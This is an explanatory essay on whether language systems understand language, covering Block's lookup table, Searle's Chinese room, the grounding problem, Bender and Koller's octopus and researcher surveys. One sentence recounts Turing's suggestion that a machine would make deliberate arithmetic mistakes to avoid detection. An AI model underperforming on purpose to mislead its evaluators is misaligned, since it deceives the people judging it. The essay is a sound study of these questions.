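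The concept MEETING is hard for the causal account to explain, even in people. Dogs look and sound much like other dogs, so it is easy to imagine how they could cause thoughts about dogs. But meetings take place in offices, on the phone and on screens, and three people on a park bench may or may not be holding one. Chalmers considers causal theories promising for concepts close to perception but hopeless for complex ones such as democracy, and MEETING seems closer to democracy than to a colour. In *Fodor on Concept Possession*, Colin McGinn objects that being able to think about something is also an ability, which would make Fodor's theory another version of the view Fodor meant to refute.

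### Seeing how facts hang together

Philosophers who distinguish understanding from knowing often hold that understanding requires more. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, a parent tells a child that faulty wiring burned down their house. The child now knows why the house burned down, but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire and so doesn't understand why it happened. Michael Strevens argues that understanding something requires grasping a correct explanation of it.

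*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) applies a similar idea to AI. It describes human understanding as based on compact mental models of what causes what. Its example from science is the progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's theory of gravity, which explained the planets' motion by a single cause. Someone with such a model can work out what would happen if things were different.

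Suppose a team in New York moves its weekly meeting from nine to eight in the morning, and one member lives in California. A person who sees how time zones, sleep and attendance are connected will expect trouble, because that member now has to join at five. Neither most popular completion nor the 2017 Smart Reply can work this out. A 2026 language model can, but Mitchell and Krakauer are concerned with how a model arrives at its answers.

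In one test of reasoning, BERT, the transformer that Google later used in Search, came close to human performance. One item gave the argument that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to decide whether "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony" fitted the argument. Researchers later found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the dataset to remove this clue, BERT did no better than guessing.

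Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that larger models can use clues too subtle for people to notice. A correct answer about the California colleague might therefore come from something like a model of people and clocks, or from similar sentences in the training text. Changing the question, for example by using unfamiliar cities or an invented time zone, can make the second explanation less likely.

Having a concept probably takes less than this account requires. A six-year-old who knows that Mum is in a meeting has some grasp of MEETING without being able to explain why companies hold meetings. The account better describes understanding a subject, and in that sense people understand meetings to very different degrees.

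### Three systems, five verdicts

The table applies each account to the three systems.

| What having MEETING requires | Most popular completion | Smart Reply, 2017 | Language model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to use it correctly | No | In one narrow task | Largely yes |
| Drawing the right inferences | No | No | Largely yes, unless it must also take on commitments |
| Recombining it freely | No | With emails, not replies | Yes, for ordinary combinations |
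| Thinking about meetings as such | No | Probably not | Disputed |
| Grasping how the facts hang together | No | No | Explains them well, but how it does so is disputed |

Between 2017 and 2026, systems improved most on the first three accounts, which concern what a system can do with a concept. Better performance alone cannot settle the last two, because a critic can accept every correct answer and still ask what the words are about or how the model produced them. People who think understanding also includes conscious experience would add a sixth account, for which the replies are even weaker evidence.

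The usefulness criterion fits the ability account best. Someone who accepts that account can treat a wide range of useful responses as close to understanding itself, while for Fodor the same responses are only indirect evidence of understanding.

### What researchers believe

Mitchell and Krakauer describe a field split into two camps. One holds that large language models truly understand language, though not yet as well as people do. The other holds that they have learned only the form of language, because they have no experience of the world and no mental models of it. A model can use the word "tickle", for example, without ever having felt a tickle. Mitchell and Krakauer themselves suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, and that huge systems of correlations might be one of them.

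Mitchell and Krakauer cite a May and June 2022 survey of language-technology researchers as evidence of the split (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*). The survey asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. Mitchell and Krakauer report 480 respondents, which is everyone who completed the survey, but Michael and colleagues based their percentages on the 327 who had published at least two recent papers in the field.

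Agreement about text-only models was higher in the United States (61%) than in Europe (31%), and higher among men (58%) than among women (37%). For models that also learn from other data, such as images, overall agreement rose to 67%. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure how well a model understands language. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought the field should, so some of the disagreement may be about the word. Two people could agree on everything a model does and still give different answers.

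Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36% selected language understanding as something that current models lacked. Højer and colleagues see this as a change since 2022, but the two results are hard to compare because the earlier question was about what a text-only model could achieve in principle, while in the later one respondents selected missing qualities from a list. Leaving a quality unselected does not necessarily mean believing that models have it. For example, 47% did not select embodiment, or having a physical presence, as something that systems like ChatGPT lack. About 71% disagreed that current models were intelligent.

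Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, the related question of whether language models know things. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. More people in both groups accepted that language models could know things in principle (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). All three surveys are older than the models of 2026.

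### Chomsky and Norvig

The linguist Noam Chomsky and Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, had a well-known dispute about whether statistical models help scientists understand language, not whether the models themselves understand it. At MIT in 2011, Chomsky criticised researchers who count a model as a success when it matches data without explaining it. Norvig replied in an essay that accurate prediction is a legitimate part of science and that language may be too complicated to be described by a few elegant rules.

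Whether a language model understands English is a separate question from whether it helps linguists understand English. A model might understand every email it receives and still be too complicated for linguists to learn much from it. Linguists might learn a great deal from a short grammar of English, although nobody would say that the grammar understands the language.

Chomsky's doubts go back to 1957, when he argued that a statistical model could rate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as remote from English as the same words in reverse order, although only the first is grammatical. Modern models do much better than he expected. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model has to give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner report that current models pass many tests of this kind, and that researchers damaged a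 model's ability to choose the right verb form by erasing information about singular and plural from its internal states.

These results count against the claim that nobody could learn grammar from data alone. They do not refute Chomsky's argument that children need innate knowledge of grammar, because language models learn from far more words than any child hears. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) take a position between Chomsky's and Norvig's. They argue that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of human language, even if they do not reveal all the mechanisms behind it.

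## Right answers from lookup tables and rule books

Chomsky and Norvig disagreed about whether accurate prediction explains language. Philosophers have similarly disagreed about whether giving the right answers is enough for understanding it. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their conversation alone. Ned Block and John Searle later described imaginary systems that converse perfectly but, they argued, understand nothing.

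### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too unclear to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Later writers usually simplify the game to a judge who has to tell a machine from a person.

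The questions can be about anything. In one example, the player is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing doesn't mention the error, but later in the paper he suggests that a machine would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid detection. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He meant passing the test to be enough to show thinking but not necessary for it, since he accepted that a machine might think so differently from people that it would fail.

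The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet prompted by emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody could know that other people think if this standard were applied strictly. In practice, people have a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and examiners use conversation to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined such an exam for a machine whose sonnet compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks why not a winter's day, which would scan just as well, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

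This test is harder than the usefulness test Henderson and colleagues proposed for Smart Reply, because the examiner can choose questions that expose a memorised answer. Smart Reply could not have taken the exam, since it had no way to defend its suggestions. A 2026 language model that drafts "I land at 6:40 pm" can also explain that airlines give arrival times in the local time of the destination.

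### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block doubted that human judges were reliable. ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it ranked "father" above "everybody" and asked what else came to mind about the father. Its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

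Block therefore removed the judge and considered a stronger version of Turing's idea, in which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence.

People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose a large team of programmers lists every one in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints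 the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way for the full hour.

Block's argument has this structure:

1. If the capacity to respond sensibly to any remarks is enough for intelligence, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine could have that capacity just by looking up replies that people had stored in it.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

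Two systems could therefore give equally good answers in every possible conversation even though only one of them was intelligent. The difference would lie in how they produced the answers. Block calls this view psychologism.

### The size of the table

The table would be absurdly large. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes "utterly arbitrarily" that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

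(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

A smaller version stores the conversations as a tree, with one reply to each remark. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences then vary, which reduces the figure to (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰. The tree is still too large to build, because it would need 10⁹⁰ branches by the interrogator's sixth remark, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents were defining intelligence, and a single imaginable exception refutes a definition, just as a definition of life would fail if it counted paper clips as alive. His argument has much less force against someone who claims only that, in the actual universe, sensible replies to unlimited questions are excellent evidence of intelligence. The size of the table supports that claim, because nothing we could build would pass a long and varied test by looking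 up whole conversations.

### Whose intelligence is it?

One objection to Block is that people program every computer, so his reasoning would deny intelligence to all of them. He answers that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, much as children do even though their parents raised them. But if his lookup machine makes a clever pun, it is because one of the programmers thought of that pun for that point in the conversation.

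Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant but is no evidence that he is good at chess. But Block adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy, because it would still do only the most elementary processing.

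Critics charge that a language model only echoes the people who wrote its training text. On Block's account, a model that does this could still be intelligent. To conclude that it isn't, the critics would also have to show that the processing behind the echo is trivial.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the capacity to respond sensibly without the search for answers growing exponentially. This would exclude the lookup table but not a transformer, since the computation that attention needs grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Block replied that Dennett had conceded the main point, because the new definition includes a condition on how a system works inside.

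The paper *Behaviorism and psychologism*, whose title is nearly the same as that of Block's paper, rejects his diagnosis and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had already argued that ignorance of recent news, which the programmers could not have known about, would not show a lack of intelligence, because an intelligent castaway who had missed the last 25 years would do no better.

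### Search logs, approved replies and networks

Most popular completion works much like Block's machine, since it also looks up stored strings by how they begin. Any wit in its suggestions comes from the people who searched for them. But its table has no entries for many beginnings, such as "cheapest flights from seattle to". It therefore performs worse than Block's machine, and someone who looked only at its behaviour would reach the same verdict as Block.

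Smart Reply also resembles Block's machine in having a list of approved replies, but Block's programmers decide which sentence answers which remark, while Google left that choice to the network. In any case, having only a few possible outputs is little evidence for or against understanding. A thermostat that can only switch the heating on or off understands nothing, but a paralysed patient who can only blink for yes or no may understand every word the doctor says.

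The 2017 Smart Reply had no stored entry for an email such as "Can you bring the cello to Thursday's rehearsal?", but it could compute a vector for the email and score the approved replies, even if nobody had ever sent that sentence before. Block's argument therefore doesn't show whether Smart Reply had any understanding. Block thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem-solving, but admits that he can't say much more about it. Smart Reply added up embeddings and passed the sum through three layers, which does not seem very rich.

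A large language model is even further from being a lookup table. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or about one bit for every sixty of Block's 10¹⁵ possible opening remarks. It cannot store a separate reply to each remark, so if it answers most of them sensibly, it must be using something that many remarks have in common.

One could still list such a model's replies to every text up to a certain length, and the result would be a table like Block's. Block argues that one could tabulate a person's responses in the same way, but he doesn't conclude that people are tables. By his reasoning, then, being able to tabulate the model's replies doesn't show that the model is just a table, as critics sometimes claim it does.

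Block also imagines a hybrid machine that gives critics a better comparison. It has a fairly small number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's, and it might converse as well as a bored or distracted person. A language model could be a gigantic version of this hybrid, with many remembered passages and many tricks for adapting them. The experiments that Millière and Buckner describe count against the idea that models rely mainly on remembered passages, because transformers could use a word in a grammatical position where it had never appeared in training. They count less against tricks, which can also work on new sentences, as BERT's reliance on words like "not" worked on arguments it had never seen. To tell rich processing from an enormous bag of tricks, researchers have to look at what happens inside the network.

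### The Chinese room

Block's argument leaves open the possibility that a better program could understand. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding.

His example was a program from Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Did he eat it? The story doesn't say, but people answer no because they know how restaurants work. The program gave the same answer, using a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that it literally understood the story.

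Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to hand back certain symbols in response to others, recognising them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the batches are a description of restaurants, a story and some questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are the answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, even though he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger.

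The argument runs as follows:

1. A person who knows no Chinese could carry out, by hand, any program for answering questions in Chinese.
2. That person would not come to understand Chinese by doing so.
3. If the person carrying out the program doesn't understand Chinese, then nothing else in the room does either.
4. So carrying out a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's explanation is that a program works on symbols by their form alone, so it has syntax, or rules for arranging symbols, but no semantics, or meaning. He accepted that machines can think, since he considered human beings to be machines that do. But he claimed that brains produce understanding through their biological causal powers, and that running a program is not enough to gain those powers.

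A person could carry out the program by hand only in principle. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token. At one operation per second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token, and the reply "I land at 6:40 pm" contains several. This is a reason to be wary of the image of a man leafing through a rule book, which makes the process seem far simpler than it is. But Searle could answer that he still wouldn't learn what the symbols mean, however much arithmetic he did.

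Almost everyone agrees that the man in the room would not understand Chinese. A defender of language models who thinks the right program is enough for understanding has to reject premise 3, which infers from the man's ignorance that nothing else in the room understands Chinese either. A more cautious defender can accept Searle's conclusion, because it concerns programs by themselves, and might say that a language model understands partly because of where its words came from or how people and devices connect it to the world.

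### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the notes and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. In a computer, the man corresponds to the processor, which nobody expects to understand an email on its own.

Searle replies that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either, because it is just a part of him.

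This conclusion needs a further assumption, because a part of a person can do things that the person cannot. For example, someone's immune system can recognise a virus they have never heard of. Searle would probably call that a metaphor, as he does when people say that a thermostat "perceives" the temperature. But he needs a reason to think that the memorised system's understanding would also be a metaphor.

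Searle offers two arguments against the reply. The first is that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. The second is that if a program with suitable input and output were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand something too, since digestion can be described as information processing. The stomach argument works only against a very loose version of the reply, because a stomach can't give sensible answers to questions about a burnt hamburger and whatever someone asks next. The squiggle argument is more serious, but it assumes that the Chinese part knows only which symbols follow which, and defenders of the reply dispute that.

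Searle complains that the systems reply assumes what it should prove, and his opponents can make the same complaint about him. This hurts his argument more, because he set out to prove that a program could never be enough for understanding, and his opponents need only show that he hasn't proved it. Even if they succeed, it doesn't follow that any actual program understands anything.

### Robots, water pipes and other minds

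The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections with real hamburgers. Searle notes that proponents of this reply concede that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know where the signals come from or what his symbols do. His ignorance shows that the robot doesn't understand only if the systems reply has already failed, because the robot reply is about the robot and not the man inside it. The idea that causal connections can give words their meaning belongs to the debate about grounding.

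Defenders of the brain-simulator reply imagine a program that reproduces every nerve signal in the brain of a Chinese speaker. They ask whether we can deny that this program understands Chinese without also denying that the speaker does. Searle responds by replacing the nerve cells with water pipes. There is a pipe for every connection in the speaker's brain, and the man opens and closes valves according to a rule book so that the right answers come out. Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. He says a simulation copies the pattern of the signals but not the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

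Whether a simulated mind would understand anything depends on what kind of thing understanding is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* compares simulations of the mind with simulations of the weather, which are useful for study but don't get anyone wet. A simulated calculator, however, really does add, because adding depends only on getting from the right inputs to the right outputs by suitable steps. Searle thinks understanding is like rain, while his opponents think it is like addition. He never identifies the causal powers that brains have and pipes lack, because he treats this as a question for science, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. Until someone answers it, his opponents can doubt that there are any such powers beyond the pattern itself.

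The other-minds reply repeats Turing's point that we know only from their behaviour that other people understand, so we should judge computers the same way. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to others when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. This is a good answer to the objection as it stands, because even a reliable sign of understanding can occur without it. But it gives little help to anyone who has to judge a particular system. Searle says we credit dogs with mental states because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of similar stuff to us. A language model isn't made of similar stuff, and its behaviour has a possible rival explanation that a dog's doesn't, because the model has learned from an enormous record of what people who do understand have written.

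Block agreed with Searle that some programs could imitate a person without thinking. He gave the example of a robot whose computer holds a description of someone's psychology and works out what that person would say. He thought this robot was not intelligent because the causal relations among its inner states do not mirror those among ours. But he rejected Searle's general conclusion and held that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. On this view, whether a system running a program understands depends on the details of its processing.

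### Hearing the news in French

Many people feel that experience is missing from the room, since nobody in it hears or reads a Chinese sentence and has its meaning come to mind. The philosopher Galen Strawson gives an example of this kind of experience. Jack, who speaks only English, and Jacques, who speaks only French, listen to the same news broadcast on French television. According to *The Nature of Cognitive Phenomenology*, Strawson argues that the two men have different experiences because Jacques also has an "understanding experience".

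The same article quotes a sentence that can produce a similar change in readers: "The boy the man the girl saw chased fled." Most people find it baffling at first. It means that a girl saw a man, the man chased a boy, and the boy fled. Once readers work this out, the sentence seems different, although the text is the same.

Some philosophers explain such differences by ordinary sensations and images. Jacques hears where one French word ends and the next begins, and he may picture the events in the report. Even if there is a special experience of understanding, it might accompany understanding without being part of it, as a feeling of effort accompanies lifting a suitcase. Comparing Jack and Jacques can't show whether the experience is part of understanding, because Jacques has both the experience and the ability to answer questions about the news, and Jack has neither.

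A better test would separate right answers from understanding. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, looks for cases in which people believe something and can reason about it without really grasping it. Most people readily believe that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, but they grasp it better when they picture an apple seed next to a basketball. Someone who has never been able to see colours may know all the science about red, and could draw more correct conclusions about colours than most people. Yet it seems natural to say that this person doesn't fully grasp what it is for a tomato to be red.

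Bourget uses these cases against the theory that grasping a thought is the ability to draw the right inferences from it. He also raises a mathematical problem. Suppose how well someone grasps a thought is the share of its consequences they can infer. A brain can infer only a finite number, k, of a thought's infinitely many consequences. As the number of consequences counted, n, grows without limit, k/n approaches zero, so nobody would grasp anything. This refutes only a version of the theory that counts every consequence equally. Defenders can count only the relevant ones, but then they face Fodor's problem of saying which ones those are.

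Bourget prefers the theory that grasping a thought is a matter of conscious experience. In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, McSweeney endorses his arguments and develops a related theory that people grasp something by matching what they experience with what they are thinking about.

### Understanding without experience

Functionalists, in contrast to Bourget, hold that a system understands if its inner states play the right functional roles, whether or not it feels anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a version of this view on which running a program could create understanding without necessarily creating consciousness. *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* reports that some researchers think computers need not be conscious as long as they match or exceed human performance at certain tasks. Block's machine is a problem for that last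 position if performance is all that matters, but not for functionalists who also care about how a system produces its answers.

One of Bourget's own examples helps the functional side. He knows that the Sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, and he can infer that the Sun is bigger than his house and would make a bad tennis ball. But he says he doesn't really grasp the figure. If the numeral stood for a number ten times as large, nothing in his mind would be different. He concludes that people mostly handle large numbers with symbols and rules that let them imitate a thinker who does grasp the numbers.

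If that is right, an astronomer calculating with the Sun's volume is in a similar position to the man in the Chinese room. Yet we would ordinarily say that the astronomer understands how big the Sun is, and much better than a child who has seen the apple seed and the basketball. Much of what we call understanding, especially in science, seems not to require the kind of grasp that involves experience, though Bourget may be right that people sometimes lack it.

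Strawson also supplies some evidence for the functional view, although he rejects it. In *Mental Reality*, he notes that our ability to interpret speech seems to depend on processes we don't experience. Jacques has no idea how he turns sounds into words and words into sentences. If most of understanding French is unconscious processing, the functionalist can ask why all of it couldn't be.

Strawson answers that only a being capable of experience can have mental properties. He admits that this expresses an intuition and is not an argument, but he does give an argument in *Real Intentionality v.2*. If a state of an unconscious thing could be about something because it carries information about it, then a puddle that reflects the moon would be about the moon, and countless other effects would be about their causes. Strawson thinks the only good way to avoid this conclusion is to require experience.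 Computers and books are about things only because people give them their meaning.

Functionalists usually reply that a state must be able to get things wrong as well as carry information, and a puddle can't be mistaken about the moon. Strawson objects that a tree can be in the state it normally enters in certain weather when that weather is absent, and can die as a result. A functionalist could accept that the tree represents the weather in a very minimal way and still see an enormous difference between the tree and a language model that detects a clash between two appointments. That reply makes understanding a matter of degree, which seems easier to accept than denying that anything without experience could understand a word.

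### Consciousness and moral status

The two views make little practical difference for most popular completion and Smart Reply, because hardly anyone thinks either system has experiences, and neither can do enough with language to have much functional understanding. The views differ over current language models. Someone who holds that understanding is functional can say a model understands an invitation if it can answer questions about it, spot a clash with another appointment, and do both by suitable inner processes. Someone who holds that understanding requires experience must first find out whether the model is conscious. The quality of its replies is poor evidence of consciousness, since a model trained on human writing could describe the taste of coffee convincingly even if it had never tasted anything.

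Whether a system understands language also doesn't settle whether it is conscious. If understanding is functional, a model could understand every email in an inbox and feel nothing. A system may also be conscious without understanding language. A newborn baby is conscious before it understands any sentence, and Searle is conscious in his room though he understands no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a robot that has the consciousness and desires of a dog but doesn't understand language. A verdict of understanding would imply consciousness only if understanding requires experience, and then one would need evidence of consciousness before reaching the verdict.

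Moral status, or whether something's interests matter for its own sake, is another separate question. Strawson calls the line between beings that have experiences and things that don't "of supreme moral importance". He thinks the line is sharp, though we can't be sure where it falls among simple animals. On his view, a language model with no experiences would have no welfare to protect, however well it understood its users. A much less capable system would have some if it could suffer.

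## Whether words learned from text can refer to the world

The word "Seattle" refers to a city. Reference is this relation between a word and the thing it is about, and grounding is whatever establishes it. Someone who lives in Seattle can point to the city, but a language model that learned from text alone has encountered only the name. The man in Searle's Chinese room was in the same position with the Chinese word for hamburger. Some linguists and philosophers conclude that such a model's words don't refer to anything. Others reply that people who live in the world wrote the text, and that this may connect the model's words to the world well enough for them to refer.

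### The company a word keeps

In the 1950s, the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that the contexts in which a word appears reveal its meaning, an idea called the distributional hypothesis. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) connects this hypothesis with the way language models learn. The table gives invented counts of how often three words occur near four others in a collection of letters.

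| | eat | ripe | tie | pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coconut | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| mango | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| rope | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 |

Each row is a vector. A common measure of similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For "coconut" and "mango", this gives (6 × 8 + 3 × 6) ÷ (7 × 10), or 0.94. For "coconut" and "rope", it gives (2 × 6) ÷ (7 × 10), or 0.17. The counts alone place "coconut" closer to "mango" than to "rope". Neural networks learn their embeddings instead of counting, but they learn them from the same kind of evidence.

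Suppose a clerk replaces every word in the letters with a code number, so that "coconut" becomes 17 and "mango" becomes 23. The similarities stay the same. A reader of the coded letters could discover that 17 is used much like 23, but apparently not that 17 refers to coconuts.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made this difficulty famous in 1990. He imagined a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition is a string of unfamiliar characters, so looking up a word leads only to more definitions and never to an actual horse or chair. The symbol grounding problem, as Harnad called it, is how the symbols inside a machine could have a meaning of their own, and not just one that people read into them.

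Harnad was criticising programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Unlike Searle, he thought the problem could be solved, by tying some symbols to an ability to recognise things through the senses. The other symbols could then get their meaning from definitions. For example, a learner who can already recognise horses and stripes can understand "zebra" from a description. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest from a dictionary.

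A dictionary is not representative of the text that language models learn from, which also includes recipes, quarrels and travel directions. But *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies Harnad's problem to text in general, because written words are symbols too.

### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that no amount of text would solve the problem. By form, they mean anything observable about language, such as ink, pixels or sounds. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to get across, their communicative intent:

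M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller call the set of expressions E and the set of intents I. Their relation M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. Understanding e means working out i from it. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its standing meaning, which stays constant across uses. "It's cold in here" always concerns the temperature, but the speaker may want someone to shut a window. Both relations connect expressions to things outside language, in this case a room and a window.

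In Bender and Koller's main thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts to answer A in B's place.

The octopus manages small talk well, because its replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that when A wrote about similar things. A is satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who begs for help making a weapon from a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because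 a useful answer requires matching words with real objects. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar plea.

The octopus argument has held up poorly as a forecast of what text-trained models would fail to do. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that later models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The octopus also had much less to learn from, because it overheard two people chatting, while a language model's training text includes survival guides. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, notes that the argument treats the octopus as analogous to a large language model, and the analogy is weakest in what each has to learn from.

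Bender and Koller had already argued that the quantity of text is irrelevant, because people constantly find new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That holds only for an octopus that works like Block's lookup table. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that A never notices anything wrong, which means a good answer about bears can't refute it. They ask whether the octopus's messages would mean anything even then.

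### The step that carries the argument

Bender and Koller's reasoning comes to this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A training text contains only expressions.
3. A learner that has only the expressions cannot work out what they are related to.
4. So a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Bender and Koller support it by imagining a model that learns from all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees a program run. It should fail if asked to run one, because nothing in its data shows what the programs do. In another example, a model receives English text and photographs with nothing to connect the two, and is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests seem unfair, but use them to show what the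 data lack.

But data about one side of a relation can reveal a good deal about the other. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that people can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity produced that movement. Similarly, people's dealings with coconuts produced what they wrote about them. How much a learner can infer about the world from text depends on the text, and a definition of meaning cannot settle that in advance.

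A year after the octopus argument, Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave the sceptical view its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They argued that a language model combines words according to probability, without regard to what they mean. The image is memorable but adds no new premise to the octopus argument, since both sides agree about the probabilities and disagree over whether meaning helps to shape them.

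Chance matters less than the name suggests, because an engineer can make a model choose the most probable token every time. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it still matters. A New Yorker giving directions to a university may choose among many wordings that all express the same belief about the subway, while a model's random choices can lead to answers that contradict one another. This argument is fair for questions on which a model's answers vary, but weak where a hundred attempts all name the same train.

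The parrot is also an odd comparison for a text-only model, which draws inferences about things it cannot see. Brandom's parrot sees the red things it names but draws no inferences about them.

### What a proof shows about learning from text

Programmers often write tests such as "assert x == 3", which pass only if the two sides are equal. A model could therefore learn something about what code does from reading tests that pass. Bender and Koller accept this, but reply that its developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret tests. English sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" offer similar clues.

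Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how far clues of this kind can go. They gave an imaginary learner an oracle, which truthfully answers whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. The learner, μ, must turn each expression e into a representation μ(e). A second program, δ, has no access to the oracle and must use the representations to decide whether two expressions are equal in a context κ. The learner succeeds if, for all valid expressions and contexts,

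⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = 1

where ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in κ.

According to their first theorem, the learner can always succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and finds the first one that the oracle reports as equal to it. It represents the expression by that string's position in the order, so "2+2" and "1+3" receive the same number.

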